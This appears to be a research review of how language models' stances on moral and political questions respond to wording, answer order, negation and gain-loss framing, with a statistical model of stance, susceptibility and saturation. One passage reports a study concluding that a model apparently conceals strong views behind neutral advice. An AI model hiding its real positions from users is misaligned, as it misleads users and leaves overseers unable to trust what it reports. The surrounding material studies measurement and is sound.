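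This answer was clearly repeatable and clearly did not resist argument, but the argument may not have overturned a firm stance, because the arguments against the law had helped to produce the 100%. If the model favoured the law to begin with, the one favourable argument may only have let it return to its own view. A fairer test of firmness would start from the model's answer without any arguments, add one opposing argument, and compare the 222 one-sided cases with the rest. Triedman and Shmatikov report their results by model and by subject area, which doesn't settle whether the one-sided cases moved less.

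The weak stances seem to have moved easily. Claude 3.5 Haiku split evenly on whether to take down historic statues. It supported removal 100% of the time when given only arguments for it, and opposed removal 97.2% of the time when given only arguments against it. When one argument in four disagreed with the rest, those figures fell to 93.3% and 59.4%.

The baseline figures also suggest that a repeatable answer can depend on how the question is worded. On six of the most divisive issues, Llama 3.1 8B took the "pro" side exactly 83.3% of the time, or five times in six. The natural explanation is that it gave one answer every time in five of the wordings and the opposite answer every time in the sixth, although the automatic scoring may instead have reversed the answers to one wording. If the model did change its answer, a tester who used only one wording would have found a perfectly repeatable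 answer whichever wording they picked.

### What a forced answer hides

MILLSTONE told the models they had to choose A or B. Suppose three models all choose a flood wall under the same instruction, so the tester records the same answer for each. One strongly prefers the wall, another has no preference and tends to pick whichever option comes first, and the third, if allowed, would have withheld an answer until it was told how often the town floods.

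*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, January 2026) reports on 24 models that compared 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, two at a time. In one version the models had to pick a value, and in the other they could also answer "equal preference" or "depends". When they could answer neutrally, even the most decisive model did so in 48.2% of comparisons, and some models did so every time. The forced version had therefore recorded many preferences that the models didn't have.

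Mahajan and colleagues then compared each model's ranking of the values with the priorities it showed in 3,000 moral dilemmas, where it had to choose an action. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation was about 0.2 when the model had to choose between values and about 0.7 when it could decline. (A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 would mean no relation.) The improvement suggests that many of the forced answers were close to noise, and that the preferences the model volunteered were stronger. But when models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, many models' correlations fell to around zero or below, because they made too few choices to produce a meaningful ranking.

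Among the neutral answers, "equal preference" suggests indifference, but "depends" could come from a model with definite views about when privacy should give way to truthfulness. Few thoughtful people would rank privacy and truthfulness without asking about the situation. A tester who treats every "depends" as a weak stance will therefore misclassify models that follow a conditional rule.

Models do not always take a neutral answer when one is available. In *Are LLMs ready for HARDCHOICES?*, Nikolaev (2026) asked models about specific issues that divide people within the same political camp, such as nuclear power and the legal status of sex work. The models answered on a five-point scale between two positions, with indifference in the middle. Both large and small models rarely chose indifference. Their answers were often incoherent, but when they took a side, they tended to take the same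 one. This looks like the opposite of what Mahajan and colleagues found, probably in part because the questions differed. It is easier to have a view on nuclear power than on truthfulness versus privacy in general. Models may also be less likely to choose the midpoint of a scale than the word "depends".

### Refusals and trained neutrality

Some models decline to give an opinion because their developers trained them to, so a tester can learn little from their refusals about how firm their stances are. In MILLSTONE, Claude Opus 4 refused to take a side on gun control in 83.3% of its answers, although it was instructed to take one. It supported gun control in 14.4% and opposed it in the remaining 2%. Counting the refusals as neutral suggests that the model has no real view, while leaving them out suggests that it favours gun control nearly nine times out of ten. Looking only at the share of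 "pro" answers, as Triedman and Shmatikov do when they list the issues on which models disagree most, makes the model appear strongly opposed.

The refusals disappeared when the prompt included arguments, even evenly balanced ones, so they weren't a firm commitment to staying out of politics, though they could also be mistaken for one. A framing test that adds a few background facts to one version of a question could have the same effect. The tester would then see a large change in the answers and might report a framing effect on the model's stance, when the change was in whether the model answered at all.

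Other features of the prompt affect how neutral a model appears. According to *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), several models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, revealed more of a position when a user made a confident claim than when a user politely asked for their view. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) found that models wrote nuanced answers to open questions on which people disagree, but tended to take sides on such questions when acting as judges or debaters. Hedging also varies with the language of the prompt. In *Clash of Languages* (2026), eleven models hedged more on the "con" side of an issue than on the "pro" side in all 16 languages, but the gap was unusually large in English and German.

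A trained habit can look like a strong stance. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) gave six models neutrally worded writing tasks on 107 Swedish political issues. GPT wrote mostly balanced texts on 77 of the issues, while most of Grok's texts argued only in favour on 50 of the issues. No model wrote mostly opposing texts on any issue, so Grok may tend to write in favour of whatever the task mentions rather than hold firm opinions about Swedish politics.

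Pradhan and colleagues provide the best evidence that neutral behaviour can have different causes. Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both gave no verdict in about 88% of their replies to users who wanted help thinking about public policy. When they had to choose a side on the same issues, Muse took a strong position on 73% of them and Sonnet on 4%. Yet Muse never presented a view as its own in 282 replies about policy. Its ratings were extreme enough to count as firm, but it did not act on them when it gave advice.

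Pradhan and colleagues conclude that Muse conceals strong views and that Sonnet mostly lacks them. They may be right about Sonnet, but training a model not to give verdicts in conversation could also soften its answers when it has to choose. Sonnet's weights are private, so outsiders cannot use a probe to check.

Testers can partly address the problem by asking each question twice, once with a neutral option and once without. If a model picks the same side both times, its stance is probably real. A model like Muse would seldom pass this test on policy questions, however strong its position, so its refusals to choose should count as missing data, not evidence of a weak stance.

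## How a firm answer can hide sensitivity to framing

A model that already chooses the same side almost every time has little room to change its answers. Suppose a change of wording moves a model's answers by 44 percentage points on an issue where its stance is weak, and by 4 points on an issue where its stance is firm. The wording may have pushed the model just as hard on both issues, so even a tester with a sound measure of firmness can easily conclude by mistake that the firm stance protected it. *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* (Huang, 2026) shows how this happens with a short formula, fitted to more than a million answers to moral dilemmas.

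### Stance, susceptibility and decisiveness

The formula describes a flip pair, which is two versions of a question that pose the same decision and differ in one response factor, such as which answer comes first. A model chooses a given side with probability

p = σ((θ ± m) / s)

where the plus sign applies to one version and the minus sign to the other.

The stance, θ (theta), runs from −1 to 1, with a tie at 0. If a town must choose between a flood wall and a library, 1 could mean full support for the wall and −1 full support for the library. Susceptibility, m, is how far the framing moves the model along that scale. One framing moves it by m towards the wall and the other by m towards the library, so the stance is midway between the two resulting positions. Decisiveness, s, is how sharply the model's answers switch as its position crosses the tie, with a lower s meaning a sharper switch.

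The remaining symbol, σ, is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that converts log-odds into a probability. It gives 50% at 0, 73% at 1, 95% at 3 and 99% at 5, so a step of the same size changes the probability much more in the middle than near the ends.

The table works through a case in which m and s are both 0.2.

| Stance on the wall | Chooses the wall, frame in favour | Chooses the wall, frame against | Gap | Log-odds in the two versions |
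|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (θ = 0.1) | 82% | 38% | 44 points | 1.5 and −0.5 |
| Firm (θ = 0.8) | 99% | 95% | 4 points | 5 and 3 |

The frame is equally strong in both rows. It moves the model's position by 0.2 each way, which makes the log-odds differ by 2m/s, or 2. The gap in percentages is eleven times smaller in the second row only because the curve is nearly flat there, an effect called saturation. Saturation makes firm stances look more resistant than weak ones even when firmness gives no protection. The Michigan question about oil supplies seems to be an example, since certainty made a difference in percentage points but not in log-odds.

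The formula also shows why a repeatable answer can be misleading. The frame reverses the model's usual answer whenever the stance is within m of the tie, however decisive the model is. A model with the weak stance from the table but ten times the decisiveness (s = 0.02) chooses the wall 99% of the time without a frame, and a tester who asked it a hundred times would probably call its answer firm. With the frame, it chooses the wall almost every time in one version and less than 1% of the time in the other.

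Huang found that adding meaningless text to a rating question usually didn't change the rating given by Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open model. But when Huang rephrased the question in logically equivalent ways, the ratings had a typical spread of 0.40 on the scale from −1 to 1.

### Telling saturation from real protection

A firm stance would really protect a model if m were smaller on issues where the stance is firm. Suppose m falls to 0.05 at θ = 0.8. The model then chooses the wall 98.6% of the time in one version and 97.7% in the other. The gap is about 1 percentage point, compared with 4 under saturation alone, and the log-odds differ by 0.5 instead of 2.

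Distinguishing these cases takes many answers, because they differ only in how often each version gets the rare answer for the library. With 20 answers per version, a tester should expect about one library answer in total, with or without protection. With 400 per version, the tester should expect 3 library answers on one version and 19 on the other without protection, and 6 and 9 with it. The tester also needs to make the same comparison on issues where the stance is weak. If the shift in log-odds is equally large on firm and weak issues, saturation explains the pattern. If the shift is smaller on the firm ones, the stance gives some real protection.

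Other kinds of data can make this sensitivity easier to detect. With an open model, a tester can read the probabilities directly instead of waiting for rare answers to turn up. Graded ratings also help, because a rating can drop from 9 to 8 when a forced choice would stay the same, though ratings can also saturate at the ends of the scale.

Stray answers can cause the opposite mistake. If 2% of the answers were effectively coin flips, perhaps because the scoring program misread them, the measured shift in log-odds in the table's example would be 1.9 for the weak stance and only 1.3 for the firm one. A tester would wrongly conclude that the firm stance protected the model from framing.

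The saturation explanation also needs checking. When the prompt did not name the framing effect, gpt-oss-120B showed almost none, which looks like saturation because the model nearly always chose the certain option. But *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* also gave the model a persona, and it then chose that option around 50% of the time under both wordings. A shift should be easiest to see near 50%, so the wording may have had little effect, unless the persona made the answers more random.

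*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports a more formal check for a ceiling effect in models that grade other models' work. The models tended to give lower grades after seeing an earlier score, and the drop seemed larger for work that had started near the top mark of 5. But the ceiling was not a sufficient explanation, because grades that started well below the top also fell, by 0.23 on average, and after statistical adjustment the distance from the top no longer predicted the size of the shift.

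### Twenty dilemmas and 1.35 million answers

Huang published the study in July 2026 and later revised it. Huang started from an earlier finding that language models lean towards answering "no" to moral dilemmas, and investigated what that lean consists of. The revised version covers ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Most of them ran at several reasoning settings, for a total of 23 configurations. The dataset contains 1,353,104 answers, nearly all from July and August 2026.

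The 20 dilemmas come mostly from historical events. In each, one option has better overall consequences and the other follows a moral rule. The main results use 18 of them, because several Claude configurations refused to answer the two about a vet.

Huang measured θ with ratings instead of yes-or-no answers, a method the study calls a graded ruler. The models rated how acceptable each action was in response to 24 versions of a question. The versions combined two scales (up to 10 or up to 100), two directions (the high end meant "acceptable" or "unacceptable"), three wordings, and two subjects (the action or its alternative). θ is the average of these ratings, on a scale from −1 (full support for the rule) to 1 (full support for the action with better consequences).

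The measure worked fairly well. Depending on the configuration, θ had a typical spread of 0.10 to 0.21 across the different ways of asking, while stances across the dilemmas covered at least 1.35 of the scale's 2 units. In the median configuration, repeating a question accounted for only about 10% of the spread. Asking in more ways therefore improved the estimate, while more repetition would have helped little.

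### What the lean towards "no" consists of

A model that answers "no" to "Do you approve?" may be expressing its stance, but it may also be responding to the word "no" itself, choosing the option that came last on the page, or tending to reject whatever the question proposes. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) shows how badly one phrasing can mislead. Small open models endorsed an action 24% of the time when the proposal was "They should" do it, and up to 100% of the time under negated phrasings.

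Huang separated the causes by testing every combination of them. Half of the questions asked whether the model approved of an action, and half asked whether it opposed the action. A consistent model says "yes" to one and "no" to the other, so the two answers should be equally common. Half of the questions listed "yes" first and half listed "no" first, which isolates the effect of position. A further set replaced the words with arbitrary labels, such as A for yes and B for no, and then swapped the labels. This shows whether the model favours a particular label or favours "yes" under either label.

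The table shows the percentage of affirmative answers minus the percentage of negative ones for seven configurations. An unbiased model would score 0 throughout. In the position column, a negative number means a bias towards the answer listed last.

| Configuration | Total, with "yes" listed first | From the answer word | From position | Pull towards the affirmative verdict, using letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
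| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | −90.8 | −69.6 | −21.2 | 3.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | −73.6 | −40.4 | −33.2 | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 5, no reasoning | −31.8 | −22.5 | −9.4 | 5.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no reasoning | 6.8 | 10.7 | −3.9 | 26.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, no reasoning | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 22.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, no reasoning | −7.9 | −3.0 | −4.9 | 42.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, high reasoning | −2.5 | −5.7 | 3.3 | −1.6 |

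Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" about 95% of the time when "yes" came first, whether the question asked if it approved or if it opposed. This was not a general tendency to reject things, because it nearly disappeared when letters replaced the words. (The letters had problems of their own, since Sonnet 4.5 also favoured B over A by about 40 points.)

GPT-5.6 Luna shows the reverse. It looks almost unbiased when it answers "yes" or "no", but when it answered with letters, it chose the affirmative 71% of the time. The July version of the study reported no such bias toward a verdict in any frontier model, but the revised version, which added newer models, found it in several.

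However, Luna's result depends heavily on how the question expresses opposition. When Huang fully rewrote the question instead of only changing "approve" to "oppose", the pull towards the affirmative verdict fell from 42 points to 13, which is no longer clearly different from zero, and a 29-point pull towards "no" appeared in the ordinary yes-no test. The 42-point pull is therefore better read as Luna's response to one kind of question than as a general trait of the model.

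### Three meanings of a bias near zero

These averages depend on which dilemmas the researcher includes. If a model's stance was far from the tie on every question, every number in its row would be close to 0, however susceptible the model was to framing. Huang therefore looked at each dilemma separately. As the formula predicts, a model answered the two versions of a question very differently when its stance was near the tie, and nearly the same when it was far from it. Fitting the formula to this pattern gives an m and an s for each configuration.

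Three configurations in which the answer word had little average effect were quite different. In the table below, a negative m means a shift towards "no". The last column is the gap that the formula implies for a dilemma exactly at the tie, based on Huang's estimates of m/s. The range comes from the 95% intervals of those estimates.

| Configuration | Average pull of the word | Dilemmas near the tie | m | s | Implied gap at the tie |
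|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, no reasoning | 0.7 | 17 of 18 | −0.03 | 0.30 | −5 (−22 to 11) |
| Gemini 3 Flash, high reasoning | −5.7 | 3 of 18 | −0.06 | 0.05 | −53 (−63 to 0) |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum reasoning | −5.7 | 7 of 18 | −0.02 | 0.03 | −34 (−94 to 7) |

Huang calls GPT-5.4 mini genuinely robust because hardly any shift appeared, even though nearly all the dilemmas were close enough to the model's tie point between verdicts to reveal one. The study's supplement more cautiously describes this as a failure to detect an effect, since the interval for m still includes values that would matter in other models. The robustness also applies only to changes in the answer word and its position. With letters, numbers or symbols as labels, the same configuration favoured the affirmative verdict by 22 to 31 points.

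Saturation probably masks the framing effect in Gemini 3 Flash. The model takes extreme positions, often different from those of other models. On a dilemma set in Rwanda, its stance was 0.99 in favour of the action with better consequences, while the average for frontier models was −0.67. Only three dilemmas were near the tie, so its average framing effect was bound to be small. The fit suggests a strong pull towards "no" and a weaker one towards whichever answer came first, which partly cancel when "yes" is first. The evidence for this is thin, because it rests on three dilemmas and the interval for the pull towards "no" reaches almost to zero.

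Opus 5 switches sides so sharply that its answers are nearly all-or-nothing, and the data are compatible with almost any gap at the tie. But m is probably no larger than 0.05, so the wording could reverse the answer only on dilemmas very close to the tie. Whether this counts as robust depends on what the tester wants to know. A small m means few issues are at risk, but the effect on those issues is severe if m/s is large.

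Saturation made the average pull misleading for only a few of the 23 configurations, mainly those with few dilemmas near the tie or a very small s. The rankings by m and by average pull were almost the same across all 23, with a correlation of 0.98 for both the word and the position.

Decisiveness also differs from temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model samples its answers. Huang kept the temperature at 1 throughout, and s still ranged from 0.03 to 0.95. In two open models, s was about 0.3 without reasoning and roughly half that when the models reasoned before answering, although the sampling had not changed.

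### Reasoning and free-text answers

Reasoning reduced the largest biases but did not help everywhere. With "yes" listed first, the lean towards "no" fell from 91 points to 22 in Sonnet 4.5, from 74 to 42 in Haiku 4.5, and from 32 to 4 in Opus 5. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning cut the effect of position from 13 points to 2 but left the effect of the word at about 15. GPT-5.4 mini had almost no bias without reasoning, but leaned towards "yes" by 19 points with a little reasoning and by 11 with a lot. Luna's total yes-no bias stayed at 7 to 9 points, while its bias towards the affirmative verdict fell from 42 points to 22.

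The fits for Haiku 4.5 show why a smaller average can be hard to interpret. For the answer word, reasoning cut m from 0.42 to 0.17, but it also cut s from 0.38 to 0.14, so the implied gap at the tie hardly changed (50 points before, 54 after). Reasoning seems to have narrowed the range of dilemmas on which the wording could reverse the answer, without shrinking the effect on a dilemma where the model was evenly split between the answers.

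Asking a model to reason also doesn't guarantee that it will. At the low setting, Sonnet 4.6 used no reasoning on 96.5% of questions. It typically used seven tokens (words or parts of words) when given a budget of 8,000.

Letting the model answer in its own words avoids the problem of labels. Huang asked 21 of the configurations to state what they would do, without a yes, a no or a letter, and had two other models classify the answers. Both classifiers found the same clear choice in 97.5% of the 23,035 answers, and they disagreed only about whether the model had chosen at all. The choices also agreed well with the graded ruler, with a median correlation of 0.87.

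Free text is therefore a good way to find out which side a model is on. It does not solve saturation, because the model still picks one side nearly every time. If a tester reframed the dilemma itself and the model gave the same free-text answer, the frame could still have shifted the model's position without bringing it near an even split between the two sides.

### Whether susceptibility falls as the stance grows

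Huang's fits use a single m for all the dilemmas in a configuration, so they cannot test whether m is smaller where the stance is firmer. In any model that follows the formula, the gap between two versions closes far from the tie even if firm stances give no protection. Real protection would make it close faster. The study therefore shows that protection isn't needed to explain the pattern in its data, but it does not rule protection out.

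In a follow-up experiment that allows a rough check, Huang used the existing fits for Haiku 4.5 without reasoning to predict its answers to ten new dilemmas, and fixed the predictions before looking at any yes-no answers. The average predictions were fairly close, at 44 points for the pull towards "no" (the actual figure was 49) and 37 for position (the actual figure was 32). Predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 for the word and 0.39 for position. For position, reusing the old average would have worked better than the formula.

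Huang also lists the results for each dilemma, so weaker and firmer stances can be compared. On the five new dilemmas where the stance was closest to the tie, the word "no" had an average pull of 54 points, compared with 44 on the other five. The formula, with its constant m, predicts 49 and 39. Position had an average pull of 36 and 27 points, against predictions of 41 and 33. The pull therefore declined about as much as expected from saturation alone, with no sign that a firmer stance gave extra protection.

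That is only a hint, because ten dilemmas are very few and none of the stances was more than 0.53 from the tie. The pull also varied widely for reasons unrelated to the stance. Two of the dilemmas had nearly the same θ, 0.48 and 0.53, but the word "no" had a pull of 67 points on one and 17 on the other. With differences that large between issues, a tester who compares a few firm stances with a few weak ones could get almost any result.

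The study has other limits. The formula assumes that the two versions of a question shift answers by equal amounts in opposite directions, and that "oppose" is the exact complement of "approve". The text of each dilemma stayed fixed, so the results concern the form of the answer and provide little evidence about the effect of retelling the story. The models may have seen the dilemmas in training. The intervals are also somewhat too narrow because there were at most 18 dilemmas. In a simulation, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time.

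Models can also change. Between June and August 2026, one measure of Sonnet 4.6's sensitivity to answer order fell by about half, while a measure of its lean towards "no" stayed the same to three decimal places. The model's name had not changed, and Anthropic's documentation says the weights behind a name stay fixed.

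## Tests with logically equivalent wordings

Most experiments on equivalent wordings were designed to show that language models are inconsistent, not to test whether a firm stance makes them less so. Their results are still relevant to that question when they include both issues on which a model leans strongly and issues on which it barely leans. A firm stance protects a model only if its answers shift less on the issues where it leans strongly, and the difference is larger than saturation would explain.

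### Controversial topics and the lean towards "no"

*Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) tested several models, including Llama 3 and GPT-4o, on 8,000 questions covering more than 300 topics. It compared each model's answers across paraphrases, related questions, multiple-choice and open-ended formats, and four languages. The models were fairly consistent overall, and more consistent on topics uncontroversial in the United States, such as Thanksgiving, than on controversial ones, such as euthanasia.

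That is weak early evidence that firm stances protect a model, because controversy depends on how much people disagree, and a model can have a one-sided view of a controversial topic such as euthanasia. If the models leaned further on the uncontroversial topics, saturation alone would have made their answers look steadier there. Moore and colleagues also found that base models, which are trained to predict text but not further trained as assistants, were more consistent than fine-tuned models and about equally consistent on every topic. Base models are unlikely to have firmer views than assistants do, but a model can also be consistent by spreading its answers evenly over the options, whatever the wording.

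*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with people on realistic moral dilemmas. The models preferred inaction to action more strongly than people did, a tendency called omission bias. Unlike people, most of the models also tended to answer "no", so rewording the question could reverse their decisions. After comparing models with and without fine-tuning, the researchers concluded that both biases probably come from training models to be chatbots.

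Omission bias is part of a model's stance, because a model that prefers not to act should prefer it under either wording. A lean towards answering "no" is a framing effect. Suppose a model's preference for inaction adds 1 to the log-odds of not acting, and its lean towards "no" adds 1.5 to the log-odds of answering "no". Asked "Would you act?", it chooses to act 8% of the time, because both tendencies favour "no". Asked "Would you hold back?", it chooses to act 62% of the time, because "no" now means acting. A tester who used only the first question would think the model firmly opposed to acting. Huang's later study, which examined this lean, found that such flips cluster on dilemmas where the model is almost evenly split, as saturation predicts.

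### Twelve statements and their negations

In *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025) mainly studied how models change their opinions in discussion. But they also recorded how six models, most of them small and released in 2024, rated 12 statements and their negations before any discussion. The models used a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). A model that rates "Climate change is an important issue to address" at 2 should rate "Climate change is not an important issue to address" at −2, so the two ratings should add up to zero.

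When the statement about climate change was negated, Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o-mini reversed their ratings exactly, and Llama 3.1 8B and Grok 4.1 Fast came within 0.12 of doing so. Mixtral was off by 0.31. DolphinMixtral, a version of Mixtral retrained to give more varied opinions, was off by 0.90 because it disagreed with the negation more strongly than it agreed with the original statement.

The table gives the average mismatch for each group of topics, calculated from the published ratings. It leaves out a statement about God and morality because its negation ("You cannot only be a moral person if you believe in God") is too garbled to count as its opposite. The last column shows the averages without Grok, because Grok behaved very differently from the other models.

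| Topics | Statements about | Average mismatch, six models | Without Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | climate change, vaccination, a flat earth | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Disputed social issues | fairness of global wealth, abortion, social media | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Philosophy | danger of AI, free will | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Taste | Bach or Stravinsky, pizza or sushi, modern or classical art | 0.51 | 0.24 |

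With Grok excluded, the mismatch was about as small on matters of taste as on questions of scientific consensus, which suggests that weak stances are not always easy to move. The small mismatch on taste is probably due to the scale having a midpoint. Four of the six models rated all three statements of taste within 0.25 of zero, and a model that answers "neither agree nor disagree" to both versions is perfectly consistent. The largest mismatches were on free will and social media, where models tended to take a side but not an extreme one.

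However, some changes in how a model answers don't show up in the averages. DolphinMixtral's ratings of "Bach is a greater composer than Stravinsky" were spread over most of the scale and averaged −0.01. When the statement was negated, the model chose the midpoint every time, for an average of 0.00.

Brockers and colleagues also calculated the entropy of each answer, which can serve as an independent measure of firmness. It runs from zero (the rating is always the same) to 2.32 bits (all five ratings are equally likely). In 34 of the 66 pairs of ratings behind the table, the answer to the original statement was nearly certain, with an entropy below 0.1 bits. Those pairs had an average mismatch of 0.45, almost the same as the 0.47 for the rest.

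The medians, however, were about 0.05 for the near-certain answers and 0.33 for the others. Near-certain answers usually reversed almost perfectly, but eight of the 34 missed a perfect reversal by 0.9 or more. Mixtral, for example, agreed that humans possess free will and agreed that they do not, with no variation in either answer. A very decisive model should behave this way if firmness gives no protection from framing effects.

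Grok's answers were repeatable but still showed a strong framing effect. Its two ratings added up to less than zero on nine of the 11 topics and never to more than zero, so it tended to reject whichever statement it read. For example, it disagreed both that social media has a positive impact on society and that it does not. It reversed its answer exactly on whether the earth is flat. Saturation could explain that reversal and the neat ones on climate change, where Qwen and GPT-4o-mini gave ratings at the ends of the scale with an entropy of zero.

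In the discussions themselves, uncertain models did tend to change their opinions less predictably. Brockers and colleagues assigned opinions on a topic to two copies of a model, had them exchange arguments for five rounds, and grouped the results by the entropy of the answer before each exchange. Higher entropy was associated with greater variance in the next change of opinion. The correlation was 0.95 for Qwen and between 0.87 and 0.94 for Mixtral, GPT-4o-mini and Grok. It was lower and not statistically significant for DolphinMixtral (0.61) and Llama (0.38).

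These correlations look stronger than they are, because each comes from only seven to ten grouped points, and grouping removes most of the scatter. In the full statistical model, the part of the variation linked to entropy was about a tenth as large as the constant part. An opinion at the end of the scale also has low entropy by definition and can move in only one direction, so saturation probably explains some of the pattern. Finally, the result concerns arguments, which, unlike negated statements, can give a model a reason to change its stance.

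### "Should" and "should not"

*Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, a January 2026 audit, tested negation on harder questions. It gave 16 models 14 moral dilemmas, such as whether a repairman should rob a store to pay for surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability. Each model had to agree or disagree 30 times with "He should rob the store" and 30 times with "He should not rob the store."

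The audit counts disagreement with "should not" as endorsing the action, which is why small open models appear to endorse it so often when the wording is negated. The models' rates of agreement with each sentence show more clearly what happened. If a model is consistent and always takes a side, its agreement rates for the "should" and "should not" sentences add up to 100%.

| Models | Agreed with "should" | Agreed with "should not" | Sum |
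|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models (4) | 24% | 23% | 47% |
| US commercial models (8) | 25% | 66% | 91% |
| Chinese models (4) | 37% | 79% | 116% |

The small open models mostly disagreed with both sentences. The audit attributes this to the models overlooking the word "not", but a general tendency to answer "disagree" would produce the same figures. Cheung and colleagues found a similar tendency to answer "no".

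A model can consistently disagree with both sentences if it considers the action permissible but not required. Human coders classified 198 of the audit's responses, and only one expressed that view. Their coding also showed that the automatic agree-or-disagree measure exaggerates support. The coders found real support for the action in an estimated 34% of answers to "should" and 26% of answers to "should not", while support on the automatic measure rose from roughly 28% to 42% across all 16 models. In the coded sample, small open models gave reasons that contradicted their stated verdict 32% of the time, so it is unclear what view their verdicts expressed.

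The audit provides little evidence about firm stances because it deliberately used dilemmas without an obvious answer. One dilemma does allow a comparison. In it, a soldier has orders to fire on a building that probably shelters both terrorists and civilians. Small open models supported firing 100% of the time under both wordings. The audit describes this as ignoring the negation, but on the audit's own scale, a consistent model would give the same result. Support went from 50% to 88% among US models and from 48% to 25% among Chinese models. It therefore changed only in the groups that started near an even split, a pattern that saturation could easily produce.

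Starting near an even split did not make the shift predictable, though. On one measure, negating the question lowered commercial models' support for the action in the medical dilemmas from 41% to 7%, but raised US models' support in the robbery dilemma from 40% to 98%. The 98% figure would mean that the US models almost never agreed that a man should not rob a store. This is so odd that it suggests the figure reflects the format of the question more than a view about robbery.

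When the software always chose the most probable answer, the audit's measure of sensitivity rose by 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. This figure was calculated with an older method, and according to the audit, only the direction of the change is reliable. Reasoning seemed to reduce sensitivity. Grok 4.1 scored 0.20 with reasoning and 0.47 without it.

Changing a model's average answer need not change its sensitivity to wording. Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, tested eight small and medium-sized open models for social stereotypes using favourable and unfavourable wordings. In one benchmark, the models read a short story and had to say which of two people a description fitted, although the story gave no way to tell. Their bias was on average about twice as large when the question was worded unfavourably. Existing prompts for reducing bias lowered the average but often left the gap between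 wordings. This is consistent with a model's stance and its susceptibility to framing being separate properties, although the two wordings in this benchmark are not always strictly equivalent.

### Gains and losses in advice

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (October 2026) varied how likely a good outcome was, which comes closer to varying how clear the right advice is. It used 240 invented decisions about health, money, careers and legal disputes, such as whether to put $8,000 of savings into a friend's startup. Each decision was worded in two ways, one giving the chance of a good outcome and the other giving the chance of not getting one. Seven models answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain" and rated the risk from 1 to 5.

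The wording changed the recommendation in 32.4% of cases but almost never turned a "yes" into a "no" (0.63%). Nearly all the changes were into or out of "uncertain". The most common was from "uncertain" when the question mentioned success to "no" when it mentioned failure. Counting only complete reversals would therefore make the models look very steady. Pollsters saw something similar when they offered a middle answer, but here both versions of the question offered one.

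The models also rated the same decision as riskier when the question mentioned failure. The size of this shift depended on the odds.

| Chance of a good outcome | Extra risk under loss wording | Extra self-rated confidence under loss wording |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.535 | 0.794 |
| 40% | 0.287 | 0.555 |
| 60% | 0.209 | 0.194 |
| 80% | 0.109 | −0.138 |

The shift fell steadily as the chance of success rose, and was nearly five times as large at 20% as at 80%. If a firm view protected the models, the shift should have been smallest at both 20% and 80%, where the odds were most one-sided. A 20% chance of success ought to be a fairly clear reason not to invest, so a clear case did not protect the advice here. However, the study did not measure how firmly each model held its view, and a risky investment with an 80% chance of success may not be a clear case.

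Saturation also explains the pattern poorly. Loss wording raised the ratings most at 20%, where they should already have been high and had less room to rise. At 80%, ratings near the bottom of the scale could have hidden part of the shift. But people who rated the risk conveyed by a sample of the answers gave averages of 3.24 and 3.51 out of 5, so the answers were not generally crowded at one end.

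The confidence column suggests another explanation, which is that the models treat a larger stated probability as stronger evidence. They would then be more confident when told there is "an 80% chance that it will not" work out than when told there is "a 20% chance that it will". This fits the figures at 20%, 40% and 80%, but not at 60%, where the loss wording should have lowered confidence slightly but raised it. In a smaller test with three of the models, stating both probabilities in one sentence cut changes in the recommendation from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the same as the 7.1% disagreement between repeated answers to one wording. Telling the models to ignore the wording cut the changes only to 22.8%.

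### Making the safe option more attractive

*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (November 2026) is unusual because it partly changed how strongly the models leaned while keeping the same gain and loss wordings. The models chose between a safe option and a gamble in several versions of four scenarios. In some runs, they could first read up to two, three or four cards with details such as cost and worst case. Most of these details counted against the gamble, which pushed the models towards the safe option.

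Without cards, every model chose the safe option much less often when the scenario described losses. Every model showed a smaller gap when it could read up to four cards. The table shows the results in percentage points and log-odds, with all versions of the scenarios combined.

| Model | Gap without cards | Gap with up to 4 cards | Log-odds shift without cards | Log-odds shift with up to 4 cards |
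|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59 | 2 | 10.1 | 3.7 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 3 | 6.2 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 60 | 10 | 5.2 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 8 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88 | 31 | 5.6 | 3.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67 | 58 | 4.1 | 7.1 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash is a clear example of saturation. With cards, the model chose the safe option more than 90% of the time under either wording, so its gap fell from 30 points to 8 even though the shift in log-odds stayed the same.

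In four other models the shift in log-odds also fell, so saturation may not be the whole explanation. GPT-4.1's gap shrank by 97% in percentage points and by 63% in log-odds. But these log-odds are rough, because some models always chose the safe option under gain wording, which makes the estimate depend heavily on a statistical correction. The prompt also had a different format when there were no cards. Between the two-card and four-card limits, where the format was the same, the shift in log-odds fell by about one unit in GPT-4.1 and by half a unit or less in GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, and it grew in the other three models.

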